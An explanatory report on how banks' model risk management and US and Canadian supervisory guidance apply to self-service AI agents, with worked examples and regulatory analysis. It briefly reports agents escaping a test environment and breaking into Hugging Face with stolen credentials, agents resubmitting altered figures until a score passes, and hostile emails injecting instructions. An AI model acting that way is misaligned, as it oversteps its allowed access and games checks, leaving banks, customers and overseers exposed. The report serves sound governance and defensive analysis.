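# Applying model risk management and compliance frameworks to self-service and autonomous AI

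## How model risk management works and what self-service agents change

Model risk management (MRM) is the practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring models so that their errors or misuse do not cause serious harm. Banks developed it for the statistical tools used in lending, pricing and capital planning. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and another regulator set out its standard form in a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which regulators replaced in April 2026. MRM is one part of governance, risk and compliance (GRC), an organisation's wider system of policies, risk assessments, controls, approvals and audits.

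Specialists used to build nearly everything that model risk and compliance reviews covered, and a project took months. Employees can now build an AI agent themselves in minutes. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and uses tools to act, for example by editing files, sending messages or changing records. Self-service AI means AI tools or agents that employees set up and use without a development project or a specialist team. Such an agent can work on live systems from its first day, and it may behave differently a week later because its underlying model, tools or permissions have changed. How well the older reviews work for these agents depends on the reviews' assumptions, which are easiest to see in a model that meets them.

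### One model's passage through the cycle

A bank might want a new model that uses a credit card applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within a year. It counts as a model under the April 2026 text of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates.

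The bank first adds the model to its inventory, or register of models. According to *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), an entry normally lists the model's purpose and use, its inputs and outputs, the business lines that rely on it, its materiality tier, and the status of its validation and monitoring. The entry also names an owner, in this case the head of card lending.

The bank then assigns the model a risk tier, which sets how much review it gets. Under the April 2026 guidance, materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business the output affects (for instance, the size of the loan book). The bank also considers inherent risk, which rises with complexity, the number of assumptions and poor data. A score that decides every card application goes in the top tier. A model that forecasts queues at one branch may go in the bottom tier, where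 the bank does little more than keep it on the list and check whether it has become material.

The developers then document where the data came from, which variables they tried and dropped, what the model assumes and where nobody should rely on it. The documentation lets a successor take over if a developer leaves and gives reviewers a place to track their recommendations and exceptions.

The next step is validation, independent testing of whether a model is sound and fit for its intended use. US regulators divide this work into three components.

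- Conceptual soundness concerns the design. A validator might notice that the developers trained the score only on people whom the bank had accepted in the past, so that it has seen almost nothing of the people whom the bank turned away.
- Outcomes analysis compares estimates with events. The validator takes everyone who scored at about 2% a year ago and counts the defaults. If 5% of them defaulted, the model needs adjustment or rebuilding.
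- Ongoing monitoring continues after launch. If the bank starts marketing cards to students, the formula stays the same but the applicants differ from those in the training data, and accuracy may slip month by month. Drift is the name for such a gradual change in a system's behaviour or performance after approval.

The people who do this work must provide what regulators call effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to change how a model is used. A junior validator who spots the problem with rejected applicants and cannot get anyone to delay the launch has the competence and independence but lacks the standing.

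If the validator is satisfied, a committee approves the model, usually with conditions. The committee may allow the score to be used for cards only. A manager who later wants to use it for car loans must submit further analysis, because the evidence covers only card applicants. Under the April 2026 guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it tells users about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on use.

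After a bank approves a model, it reviews it periodically. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", as quoted in *OCC Bulletin 2011-12*, a guide to the rule by the vendor ContrarianAI. The reviewer checks whether the model still works as intended and whether the existing validation is still enough. After some reviews, the bank recalibrates the model or adds an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. When the bank eventually retires the model, it switches off the software but keeps its file on the model, because a customer or a court may ask years later why the bank refused a loan.

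### Who checks whom

Banks divide these duties among three lines. The first line is the business, here the card-lending team that owns the model, uses it and answers for the results. The second line is the risk and compliance functions that check the business. *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, an article by the consultancy McKinsey with a survey of European banks, assigns the second line the jobs of deciding which AI uses count as models, setting tiers and approval requirements, validating models independently, managing the inventory and reporting to the board. The third line is internal audit. Auditors test whether the first two lines did their work and whether the rules they followed were adequate, but they do not normally repeat the validation.

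GRC adds routines that apply to much more than models. In a policy attestation, a manager signs a statement, often once a year, that a team has followed a given policy. In a vendor assessment, staff examine a supplier's security, finances and contract terms before the bank buys, and again at intervals. Auditors then sample the evidence for both. The credit score is subject to all three routines. It may use data from a credit bureau that refuses to reveal how it calculates its figures. US regulators still expect the bank to understand a vendor's product as well as it can and to monitor the product's performance.

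These routines also catch tools that fall outside a bank's definition of a model. *Bank AI Audits* (2026), from the compliance trade site Regulatory Council, argues that an internal auditor should be able to trace which decision any such tool influences, whose data it touches and who approved it. That is a sensible minimum, but it works only if somebody knows the tool exists.

### What the cycle takes for granted

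The credit score moves smoothly through all this because five things are true of it:

1. It has a bounded purpose, so a validator knows what to test it for.
2. A known person owns it.
3. It behaves the same way from one review to the next, unless its owner announces a change.
4. The same inputs give the same output, so a validator can re-run a decision and an auditor can reconstruct it later.
5. The bank has few enough models for people to review each one.

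Practitioners have named several of these assumptions. Krishan Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citigroup, lists bounded scope, stable parameters and decisions that a reviewer can reconstruct afterwards. Sharma (2026), in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, thinks they held well enough for years across credit scoring, stress testing and market risk. Narayanan and Nagaraj give a more general version, in which the model has a stable identity between reviews, with the same weights and the same kinds of input and output, until someone deliberately changes it. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, describe the assumption of stable outputs between reviews as largely implicit.

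None of the five was ever completely true. Banks have used models that retrain every month, and business teams have always kept spreadsheets that the risk department never saw. Banks monitor models because conditions can change even when the formula doesn't. But a scorecard's formula usually stays fixed, so a validator who sees worse results can look for the cause among the applicants or in the economy.

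### An agent in the complaints team

Now suppose an employee on the card-complaints team builds an agent on the bank's AI platform. The employee writes a paragraph of instructions, connects it to the team mailbox and the customer database, and picks a large language model (the text-generating system underneath most agents) that the bank rents from an outside company. When a complaint arrives, the agent reads it, decides what to look up, queries the database, perhaps more than once, and drafts a reply. The employee reads the draft and sends it.

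In that form the agent has a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves each action before it happens. After some weeks the drafts look reliable, and the employee changes a setting so that replies go out after ten minutes unless someone stops them. The agent now has a human on the loop, meaning that a person watches and can intervene. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat these as the two most tightly supervised of five levels. At the next level down, a person reads the logs once a day, and at the last, nobody reviews individual actions. The employee moved the complaints agent down a level by changing one setting, without writing new code or creating anything they would think of as a new model.

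The agent's tools undermine the assumption that it has a bounded purpose. The inventory might describe it as "drafts replies to card complaints", but if it has access to the whole customer database, it can also look up mortgages or other customers. It chooses its queries while it runs, so nobody can list them in advance as a developer lists the inputs to a scorecard. Anyone can write to the mailbox, and a hostile email may contain text that the agent treats as an instruction, giving a stranger some influence over what the agent is used for.

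A related difficulty is that an agent's permissions can change without anyone changing the agent. If the agent works through an employee's login and the employee gains access to files on suspected money laundering, the agent can read those files too. A draft reply could then reveal the suspicion to the customer, which is illegal in many countries. Earlier validation would not have caught this problem, because the agent did not yet have access to the files. A reviewer who compares versions of the agent's instructions would also miss it, because the instructions have not changed.

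The supplier of a licensed model may release a new version on a schedule unrelated to the bank's change process. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that an agent the bank validated yesterday may run on different weights today. This breaks the assumption of stable behaviour, and checking each component separately can miss the change. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a licensed language model. The vendor upgrades the model and the strategy's returns shift, but no alarm goes off because the data feed, the model and the portfolio software each work correctly on their own. In the complaints team, a new version might apologise more readily, and a customer's lawyer could read those apologies as admissions of fault.

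An agent may also run different searches and write different letters when given the same email twice, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and each choice affects the next. With good logs, an auditor can still see what the agent did on a given day, but the auditor can't count on getting the same answer by re-running the case, and a validator can't rely on a single passed test. If a validator tries 100 typical emails and finds every reply acceptable, the true failure rate could still be 3%, which is six bad letters a day on 200 emails. This follows from a standard statistical rule of thumb that puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. Outcomes analysis is harder too, because someone has to read a letter to know whether it was right, whereas a loan default is a clear yes-or-no outcome.

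Finally, colleagues copy the agent. Forty people might take the employee's instructions, adjust them and connect their own logins. The bank would then have forty-one agents with different instructions and access, possibly all listed under one author who has never seen the copies. If that author leaves, some copies may have no identifiable owner. Copying therefore weakens two assumptions: that each agent has a known owner, and that there are few enough agents to manage.

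### Numbers, change and actions

These troubles come from three separate problems: the number of systems, how much they change, and the actions they take. A remedy for one may not help with the others. In older technology, the problems can occur separately. A bank with 5,000 spreadsheets has too many systems, but the spreadsheets don't change or act by themselves. A credit-scoring model that retrains every night changes too much for an annual review, but it is only one model. A script that pays invoices by fixed rules takes actions, but they are the same every day. A population of self-service agents can have all three problems at once.

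The number of models to validate was already a burden before agents arrived. In McKinsey's survey, European banks' annual validation volumes had risen by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation in the next. McKinsey, which advises banks on this work, says automation can cut validation time by 30 to 50%, which would let the same staff validate between 1.4 and 2 times as many models. That is more than enough for 10% growth, but not for a few hundred employees each building an agent over one spring. The survey suggests that many banks leave room for this, since 32% let each business area identify and develop its own AI uses and another 43% share the work between a central team and the business areas. The other standard approach is tiering, in which people review only the agents that matter most. It works only if each agent's tier is correct and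 stays correct after changes like the one to the complaints agent, where a single setting altered the level of supervision.

MRM relies on scheduled checks, which can miss changes that happen between them. Validation before launch gives point-in-time assurance, meaning evidence that a system met its requirements on the day of the test. A material change is one large enough to require fresh testing or approval, but such changes are hard to notice in agents. Sharma worries that behaviour can change materially without any formal redevelopment, and proposes keeping the existing framework and adding continuous monitoring, meaning automated checks on the running system with thresholds that trigger action. Narayanan and Nagaraj want more than an addition to the framework. They argue that a new inventory field for tool access would not solve the problem, because people would still update the field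 at periodic reviews while the access changed in between. They are right about the complaints agent as it stands, with permissions that follow an employee's login. Their objection is much weaker where a bank's platform fixes an agent's permissions at approval and blocks later edits, since the inventory entry then stays accurate for longer.

An agent's risk depends on what it can do as well as on how accurate it is. With a credit score, a person or a fixed rule decides what to do with the result. Many lenders let the score refuse applicants automatically, but even then the possible results are few and known: approve, decline or refer to a human. Narayanan and Nagaraj stress that an agent that can write to databases and contact customers may do harm before anyone has looked at its work. They add that MRM has no terms to distinguish a system that can only read data from one that can write to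 a trading system. If two agents draft equally accurate letters but only one can refund money, a tier based only on accuracy and scope would treat them alike. Better testing does not remove that difference, so a bank has to limit what the agent can do or have a person approve the actions that are hard to undo.

### How far the technology moves between reviews

The best public AI models could improve a lot between scheduled reviews. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tracks a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are rising fast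 and becoming harder to measure. Assuming, for this calculation, that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 3.3 times in a year (12 ÷ 3.6). The horizon of the best public models would then grow roughly tenfold (2^3.3) between annual reviews, or threefold between six-monthly reviews.

METR's own estimates of the doubling time look fairly solid, but its estimates of the horizons look less so. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the assumed doubling time of 3.6 months were off by up to 10%, the horizons would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 a year.

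A tenfold longer horizon does not make an agent ten times better, however. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier work, and answering complaints is messier. The horizon also does not measure how long an agent can safely run unattended. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

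The trend also compares successive frontier models, each newly released, whereas the complaints agent's underlying ability changes only when the supplier or the bank replaces its model with a new model or version. Between replacements, any change in its behaviour comes from its instructions, tools, data or permissions. At the assumed pace, if the bank moves to the newest model once a year, the whole tenfold difference arrives on one day. If the supplier substitutes a new model every four months, the difference arrives in three steps of a little over twofold each, and at an annual review held just after the third, the agent's test results date from three models ago.

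## Whether an agent counts as a model: US and Canadian bank guidance

A bank needs to put the complaints agent through the model cycle only if the agent counts as a model. The US agencies left agents out of their new guidance in April 2026. Seven months earlier, Canada's regulator had published a definition of a model that almost certainly includes them.

### How the 2011 guidance came to work like a rule

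The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7 at the Fed and Bulletin 2011-12 at the OCC. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The Fed defined a model as any quantitative method that used "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score clearly qualified, and a spreadsheet that projected next year's deposits from an assumed growth rate arguably did too. A program that only wrote text did not obviously qualify, because text is not a quantitative estimate.

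Guidance is not law in the United States, but this guidance came to work much like a rule, partly because of its wording. In the copy that the FDIC (2024) publishes, banks "should ensure" that their policies fit the "supervisory expectations" in the document. The San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) introduced it as a text for both banks and supervisors, so banks designed their processes from the same document that examiners would use to assess them. The OCC also added a booklet on model risk to its handbook for examiners. An examiner who found that nobody independent had validated a lending model could record a supervisory criticism, a formal finding that managers have to answer and fix. Because supervisors also rate banks, few banks want to argue with them about the guidance's legal status.

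The text left room for judgment, and a bank with a few models of moderate complexity could do much less than a large one. Yet in 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, presumably because some of them had thought it did.

### What changed in April 2026

The three agencies replaced the guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, has the same text as the OCC's Bulletin 2026-13. It defines a model more narrowly than the old guidance did. A method now has to be "complex" to count, and the agencies removed mathematical theories from the list of what can make it a model. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as that found in spreadsheets, and fixed-rule software without statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The deposit spreadsheet therefore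 probably no longer counts as a model. The agencies did not define "complex", so each bank will have to decide for itself what qualifies.

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They generally exclude smaller banks, except those with many or complex models or with business outside traditional community banking. Materiality now determines how much review a model gets, and the agencies no longer mention an annual review. Banks time validation according to the model's purpose and method, how often it changes and what data are available. The agencies now describe the model inventory as "common industry practice", whereas the older guidance was mostly written in terms of what banks should do.

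The largest change is the agencies' statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This was not entirely new, since the agencies had adopted regulations in 2021 on the limited legal force of guidance, which the 2026 text cites. But its placement on the second page makes clear to both banks and examiners that the document is advice. The agencies add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of model risk. That phrase has traditionally meant conduct that departs from accepted standards of prudent banking and exposes a bank to abnormal loss.

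Another footnote excludes agentic AI models and generative ones, which produce text, images or code, from the guidance because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for these tools. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. The agencies did not define "generative" or "agentic". This doesn't affect the complaints agent, which is both, but it could matter for a trading program that learns by trial and error and places its own orders without generating any text.

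### A scorecard, a chatbot and an agent

Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets runs three systems, one of which is a card-lending scorecard. The scorecard is in scope because its points come from a statistical analysis of past borrowers. A clerk could add up the points by hand, but that is a weak reason to treat the scorecard as the simple arithmetic the agencies excluded. The bank decides for itself how material the scorecard is and how often to validate it.

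The bank also has a chatbot that summarises internal policy. An employee asks how long to keep the records of a closed account, and the chatbot finds the policy and answers in two sentences. The footnote excludes the chatbot because it is generative. It would probably have been out of scope anyway, because it doesn't estimate anything, and it probably fell outside the 2011 definition too. The bank still has to decide whether staff may rely on the summary without opening the policy, and whether anyone tests the chatbot on questions with known answers.

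The third system is an agent that handles card applications. It reads an applicant's payslips, enters the income into the scorecard, receives a score, approves or declines the application, sets a credit limit and writes to the customer. The scorecard is still a model and still in scope, but the agent is not. The difficulty is that the agencies' principles also cover how the scorecard is used, and here the agent uses it. Under the 2026 text, a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if misapplied. The bank would review the scorecard and its controls again once an agent, rather than a trained employee, supplies the inputs and acts on the result, just as it would want further analysis before using the score for car loans.

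Suppose the agent sometimes reads an annual salary as a monthly one, so that an applicant who earns $4,000 a month is entered in the scorecard as earning $48,000. The scorecard then calculates correctly from a wrong number. If this happens to one typical applicant in fifty, average recorded income rises by 22%, and ordinary monitoring of the scorecard's inputs ought to catch the error. If it happens to one in a thousand, the average rises by about 1%, and monitoring probably would not catch it. A worse case is an agent that resubmits an application with slightly different figures until the score passes. The scorecard calculates correctly each time, and the bank will notice only if it logs repeated calls.

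The guidance applies less directly to what the agent does after it receives the score. The bank must decide for itself which limits the agent may set without a person's approval, how to test the agent's letters, and whether a new version of the underlying language model requires retesting. But US law entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal, so a letter with invented reasons would be unlawful however the bank classified the agent.

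The footnote also creates an odd incentive. The bank could drop the scorecard and ask the language model to estimate the probability of default directly from the application. Because the method would be generative, the guidance would no longer apply to the decision, even though the estimate would be just as quantitative, the loan book just as large, and the method harder to validate.

### Canada's broader definition

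The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks and federally regulated insurers and trust companies. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on May 1, 2027, so there is no record yet of how it works in practice. It applies to all of these institutions in proportion to their size and risk, with no asset threshold. OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that "processes input data to generate results". The earlier version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, as the law firm DWW points out, but "results" also include text such as a summary or a letter.

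The word "agent" does not appear in the guideline, and part of the definition of a model fits agents poorly. OSFI describes a model's last component as one that presents outputs to business lines in a useful format, but an agent that raises a credit limit also acts on its output. However, OSFI adopts an international definition of AI that includes systems whose decisions "can influence physical or virtual environments", and it tells institutions to have processes for monitoring autonomous decision-making, so a bank would struggle to argue that its card-application agent was not a model.

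The agent would then go through much the same cycle as the credit score, from a stated purpose to retirement. Because the agent is autonomous, its owner would consider whether it needs alternative controls. The bank would test it in the live environment and assess the cybersecurity risk. After launch, the bank would track changes in usage, input data and outside components, including version updates. When the bank retired the agent, it would watch for effects on other systems.

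Models are still reviewed on a schedule, but certain events can also prompt a review. OSFI lists changes to algorithms, parameters or "supporting operational components", significant changes in data, and breaches of performance limits. A new version of a rented language model would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether a change in an employee's access rights would qualify, which was the gap in the earlier complaints agent example. A bank could treat permissions as a supporting component, but OSFI does not mention them. Its minimum inventory fields include a model's version, dependencies and approved uses, but not the tools it can use or the records it can change.

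OSFI treats autonomy as one factor in a model's risk rating, along with complexity, data reliability and the effect on customers. The rating determines how often and how thoroughly the bank reviews the model, and how senior the approver must be. When the complaints employee stopped approving each reply, the agent became more autonomous, and a Canadian bank should have rated it again. But OSFI doesn't say how to measure autonomy or how much weight to give it, and the bank would still have to find out that someone had changed the setting.

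Banks raised several of these problems during the consultation on OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, and the letter that accompanies the guideline records their comments and OSFI's replies. They said the definition was too broad, and OSFI kept it "intentionally broad". They also asked whether low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, could be exempt from the heavier requirements. OSFI left the rating to the institution, and only models that carry risk have to be inventoried and go through the full cycle. The policy chatbot could therefore be rated negligible and need little more than an entry on a list. OSFI told institutions to set their own criteria for when a model that keeps learning has materially changed.

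OSFI was firmer about suppliers. Banks asked for a grace period to validate vendor updates after they had gone live, and OSFI did not grant one. An institution may, however, set an exceptions policy that allows limited, specific uses before validation is complete. If the complaints team has 41 copies of its self-service agent and the supplier releases a new model three times a year, reviewing every copy after each release would mean 123 reviews a year for that team alone. A sensible bank would test the new model once and then check a few of the copies that can do the most damage. OSFI's emphasis on proportionality probably allows that, but it has not addressed the case.

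Under the Canadian approach, a bank therefore faces many of the same decisions as a US bank. But the Canadian bank will have to make them within a framework that its supervisor, OSFI, has told it to maintain, and OSFI has not promised to withhold criticism.

### Should the US agencies have left agents out?

The agencies' only stated reason for the exclusion was that the technology is new and changing quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says regulators have signalled that definitive guidance is impractical at this speed. A better argument is that the standard cycle suits agents badly, and that a validator who spent two months documenting the complaints agent could have spent that time restricting what it could do. The 2011 experience also gave regulators reason to worry that banks would treat even loose advice about agents as a requirement.

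This argument is much weaker because the agencies have promised not to criticise banks for non-compliance, so their guidance could hardly force agents into an unsuitable process. They could have written that the principles on purpose, ownership and effective challenge apply to agents, and that banks may need other methods for outcomes analysis. OSFI's guideline shows that a regulator can include AI broadly and leave the methods open, though nobody will know how well that works until supervisors begin to apply it.

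Critics who say the exclusion leaves no standard have a point about its effects inside banks. Effective challenge depends on standing, and a validator who wants to delay an agent's launch can no longer cite the guidance. Two banks could also give the same agent very different controls without either departing from federal model guidance. But supervisors are still addressing AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so these materials could reach many banks below the $30 billion line. By October, six people familiar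 with the matter were describing a wider push by banking regulators to contain AI risks, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026). In November, the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a separate framework for assessing banks' AI, including agents.

Defenders of the exclusion can also reply that banks' general duties still apply. Stanley makes this point about banks' obligation to face the risks, and Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. The general duties cover the clearest failures, such as an agent telling a customer about a money-laundering suspicion, whether or not the agent is a model. They are much less helpful to a manager who wants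 to know in advance how many test cases to run or which permissions to refuse. It is also harder to call a practice unsafe or unsound when the industry has few accepted standards for agents.

The effect of the general duties depends on how readily examiners use them, which is in dispute. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator is concerned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. If the policies stay, examiners may not formally criticize a bank that manages agents carelessly until damage has been done.

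On balance, the agencies had good reason not to require scorecard-style validation for agents. But that reason does not justify everything they left out. A bank can know which agents it has, who owns them and what they can change, regardless of how language models develop over the next year.

### The attorneys general's letter and the promised consultation

On September 24, 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa urged Congress to regulate AI. Their letter warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security", as quoted in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), which names 24 states despite its headline. They wanted federal oversight of safety testing, and they wanted safety decisions to be made by leaders free from pressure to maximise profit. The Minnesota Attorney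 General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) adds that federal law should not override state rules and that states should be able to enforce the federal law.

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the attorneys general's letter to Congress with the banking agencies' decision to exclude agentic AI from their guidance. The contrast fairly describes the political direction, but the letter is aimed mainly at companies that develop AI. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) recounts the incident and says that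 Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged dangerous actions by their own agents. These incidents give a bank reason to doubt that instructions alone will keep an agent within its intended limits, and to enforce those limits through access controls outside the agent. They do not show that a bank should validate an agent as it validates a scorecard.

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the banking agencies planned "in the near future" to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not report that they issued it, although it could have missed a notice on an agency's website or in the Federal Register.

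Two other consultations are easy to confuse with the one on AI and model risk that the agencies promised in April. Five agencies asked for views on financial institutions' use of AI in March 2021, according to the NCUA (2021), the regulator of US credit unions, but that was before ChatGPT existed. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave the public more time to respond to a proposal on how banks manage outside suppliers, which could affect banks that rent language models.

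## The OCC's framework for examining banks' AI agents

Examiners were questioning banks about AI months before the OCC gave them a framework for doing so. According to the Reuters report that PYMNTS relayed in June 2026, supervisors from the OCC and the Federal Reserve wanted to know in particular whether a bank's AI systems could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits, whether the bank could shut the systems down, and whether its vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards. Inference makes the first question harder to answer. A bank can block an agent from a file, but an agent authorised to see card payments may still work out from payments to a cancer clinic that the customer is ill.

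In June, the questions were meant only to help regulators understand how banks use AI. By October, three US regulators were asking about advanced models, according to people who spoke to Anand and colleagues. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used AI agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

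On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which contains a framework for examiners. The title comes from the term that the US administration has used for AI since September.

### A guide for examiners

The framework covers banks' everyday uses of AI, including credit decisions, payments and customer service. The OCC explains in a footnote that it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance on model risk already covers the rest. It therefore fills part of the gap the OCC and the other agencies left in April, but it is written for examiners, not banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and that it sets no enforceable standards.

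The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent refunds the wrong customers, the bank has an operational problem and perhaps a compliance problem, and it should manage them as it manages other operational and compliance problems. A bank also does not have to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk its board is willing to accept) for AI. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, and says it used AI to help prepare the text, which a human then reviewed and edited.

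The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight controls; cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; model risk management |
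| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Human oversight controls; governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

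Most of these headings are familiar from bank examinations, but the OCC's suggested way of deciding which agents deserve the most attention is newer.

### Consequence before sophistication

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential harm from an agent's failure or misuse grows. The OCC suggests classifying an agent by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much deciding and acting the bank hands over to it) and the degree of human oversight. The OCC gives less weight to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

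Suppose the rules-based agent pays any supplier invoice under $10,000 that matches a purchase order. A fraudster tricks the bank into changing one supplier's account number, and the agent pays 30 of that supplier's invoices. The bank could lose almost $300,000 before anyone arrives at work, even though the agent followed its rules. The drafting model might write a ten-page legal memo and get the law wrong, but a lawyer reads the memo before anyone relies on it.

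The April guidance excludes simple fixed-rule software, so the payments agent would fall outside model risk management. Under the November framework, however, the agent might deserve some of the bank's strictest controls. The two documents don't contradict each other, because the April guidance is about estimates and the payments agent doesn't estimate anything. But a bank that relies on its model inventory to list its risky AI would miss this agent.

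Sophistication still matters in two ways. A drafting model is low-risk only while it can do nothing except draft, and a more capable agent may be better at getting around its limits. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were supposed to stay inside a testing environment. People are also likely to check a fluent draft less carefully than a clumsy one, especially after a month of good drafts. A bank can reasonably decide how much control an agent needs based on the consequences, then consider the technology when choosing the controls.

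### What changes in the review cycle

The cycle for a credit score starts with a statement of purpose. The OCC's version for an agent is much more detailed, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients. Before launch and after any material change, a bank may document what the agent is and is not for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. An entry such as "drafts replies to card complaints" would no longer be enough, because the bank would also have to decide whether the agent may look up mortgages and whether another agent may give it work.

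This record covers more than OSFI's minimum inventory fields, which leave out an agent's tools. It could still go out of date when an employee's login gains new access that the agent inherits. The cybersecurity component may help, because the OCC suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface (the places where an attacker could get in). Security teams usually check access rights more often than validators review models, so they are more likely to notice the change.

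Morrison Foerster reports that a person on the loop should have the "authority and practical ability to intervene". The complaints agent, which sends each reply after ten minutes unless someone stops it, shows why practical ability matters. If it sends 200 replies in an eight-hour day, someone who needs two minutes to read each one carefully would spend 400 of the day's 480 minutes reading. An employee with other work to do would have the authority to stop a bad reply but little practical ability to do so. The OCC includes operating volume among the factors that may determine how closely people should be involved.

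The OCC considers some model risk principles useful for agents, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation. Relevant factors include how fast the system changes, whether it gives different outputs for the same input, and whether it depends on a supplier's model that keeps changing. For example, a bank might review a stable scorecard every two years but retest an agent each time the supplier releases a new version of its model.

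The OCC places vendor risk under assurance, alongside testing and audit. This makes sense for rented models, because a supplier's update can invalidate earlier test results. But the framework has no prescriptive requirements, so a bank sets its own deadline for retesting after an update. OSFI, which refused banks a general grace period, is stricter. A US bank could protect itself by contract, such as by requiring notice of new versions and the right to keep using the old version for some months. The US agencies' proposed guidance on outside suppliers would be a natural place to recommend such terms.

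Monitoring has to catch rare failures as well as track average performance. An agent that handles 99.9% of complaints correctly still makes a mistake about once every five working days if it handles 200 complaints a day. To catch a mistake as serious as telling a customer about a money-laundering suspicion, the bank would need an automatic check on every outgoing letter, which is one use of what the OCC calls real-time observability.

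For more consequential or autonomous agents, a bank may also test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and keep operating without it. The OCC extends this to outside agents that use the bank's channels. For example, a customer's AI assistant could file a complaint and the bank's agent could settle it, with no person involved on either side.

### Tiering a meeting summariser and a refund agent

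The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers. The example below uses the OCC's three grounds for classification, but its scales, scores and cut-offs are invented for illustration and are not the OCC's. Each ground gets a score from 1 to 3:

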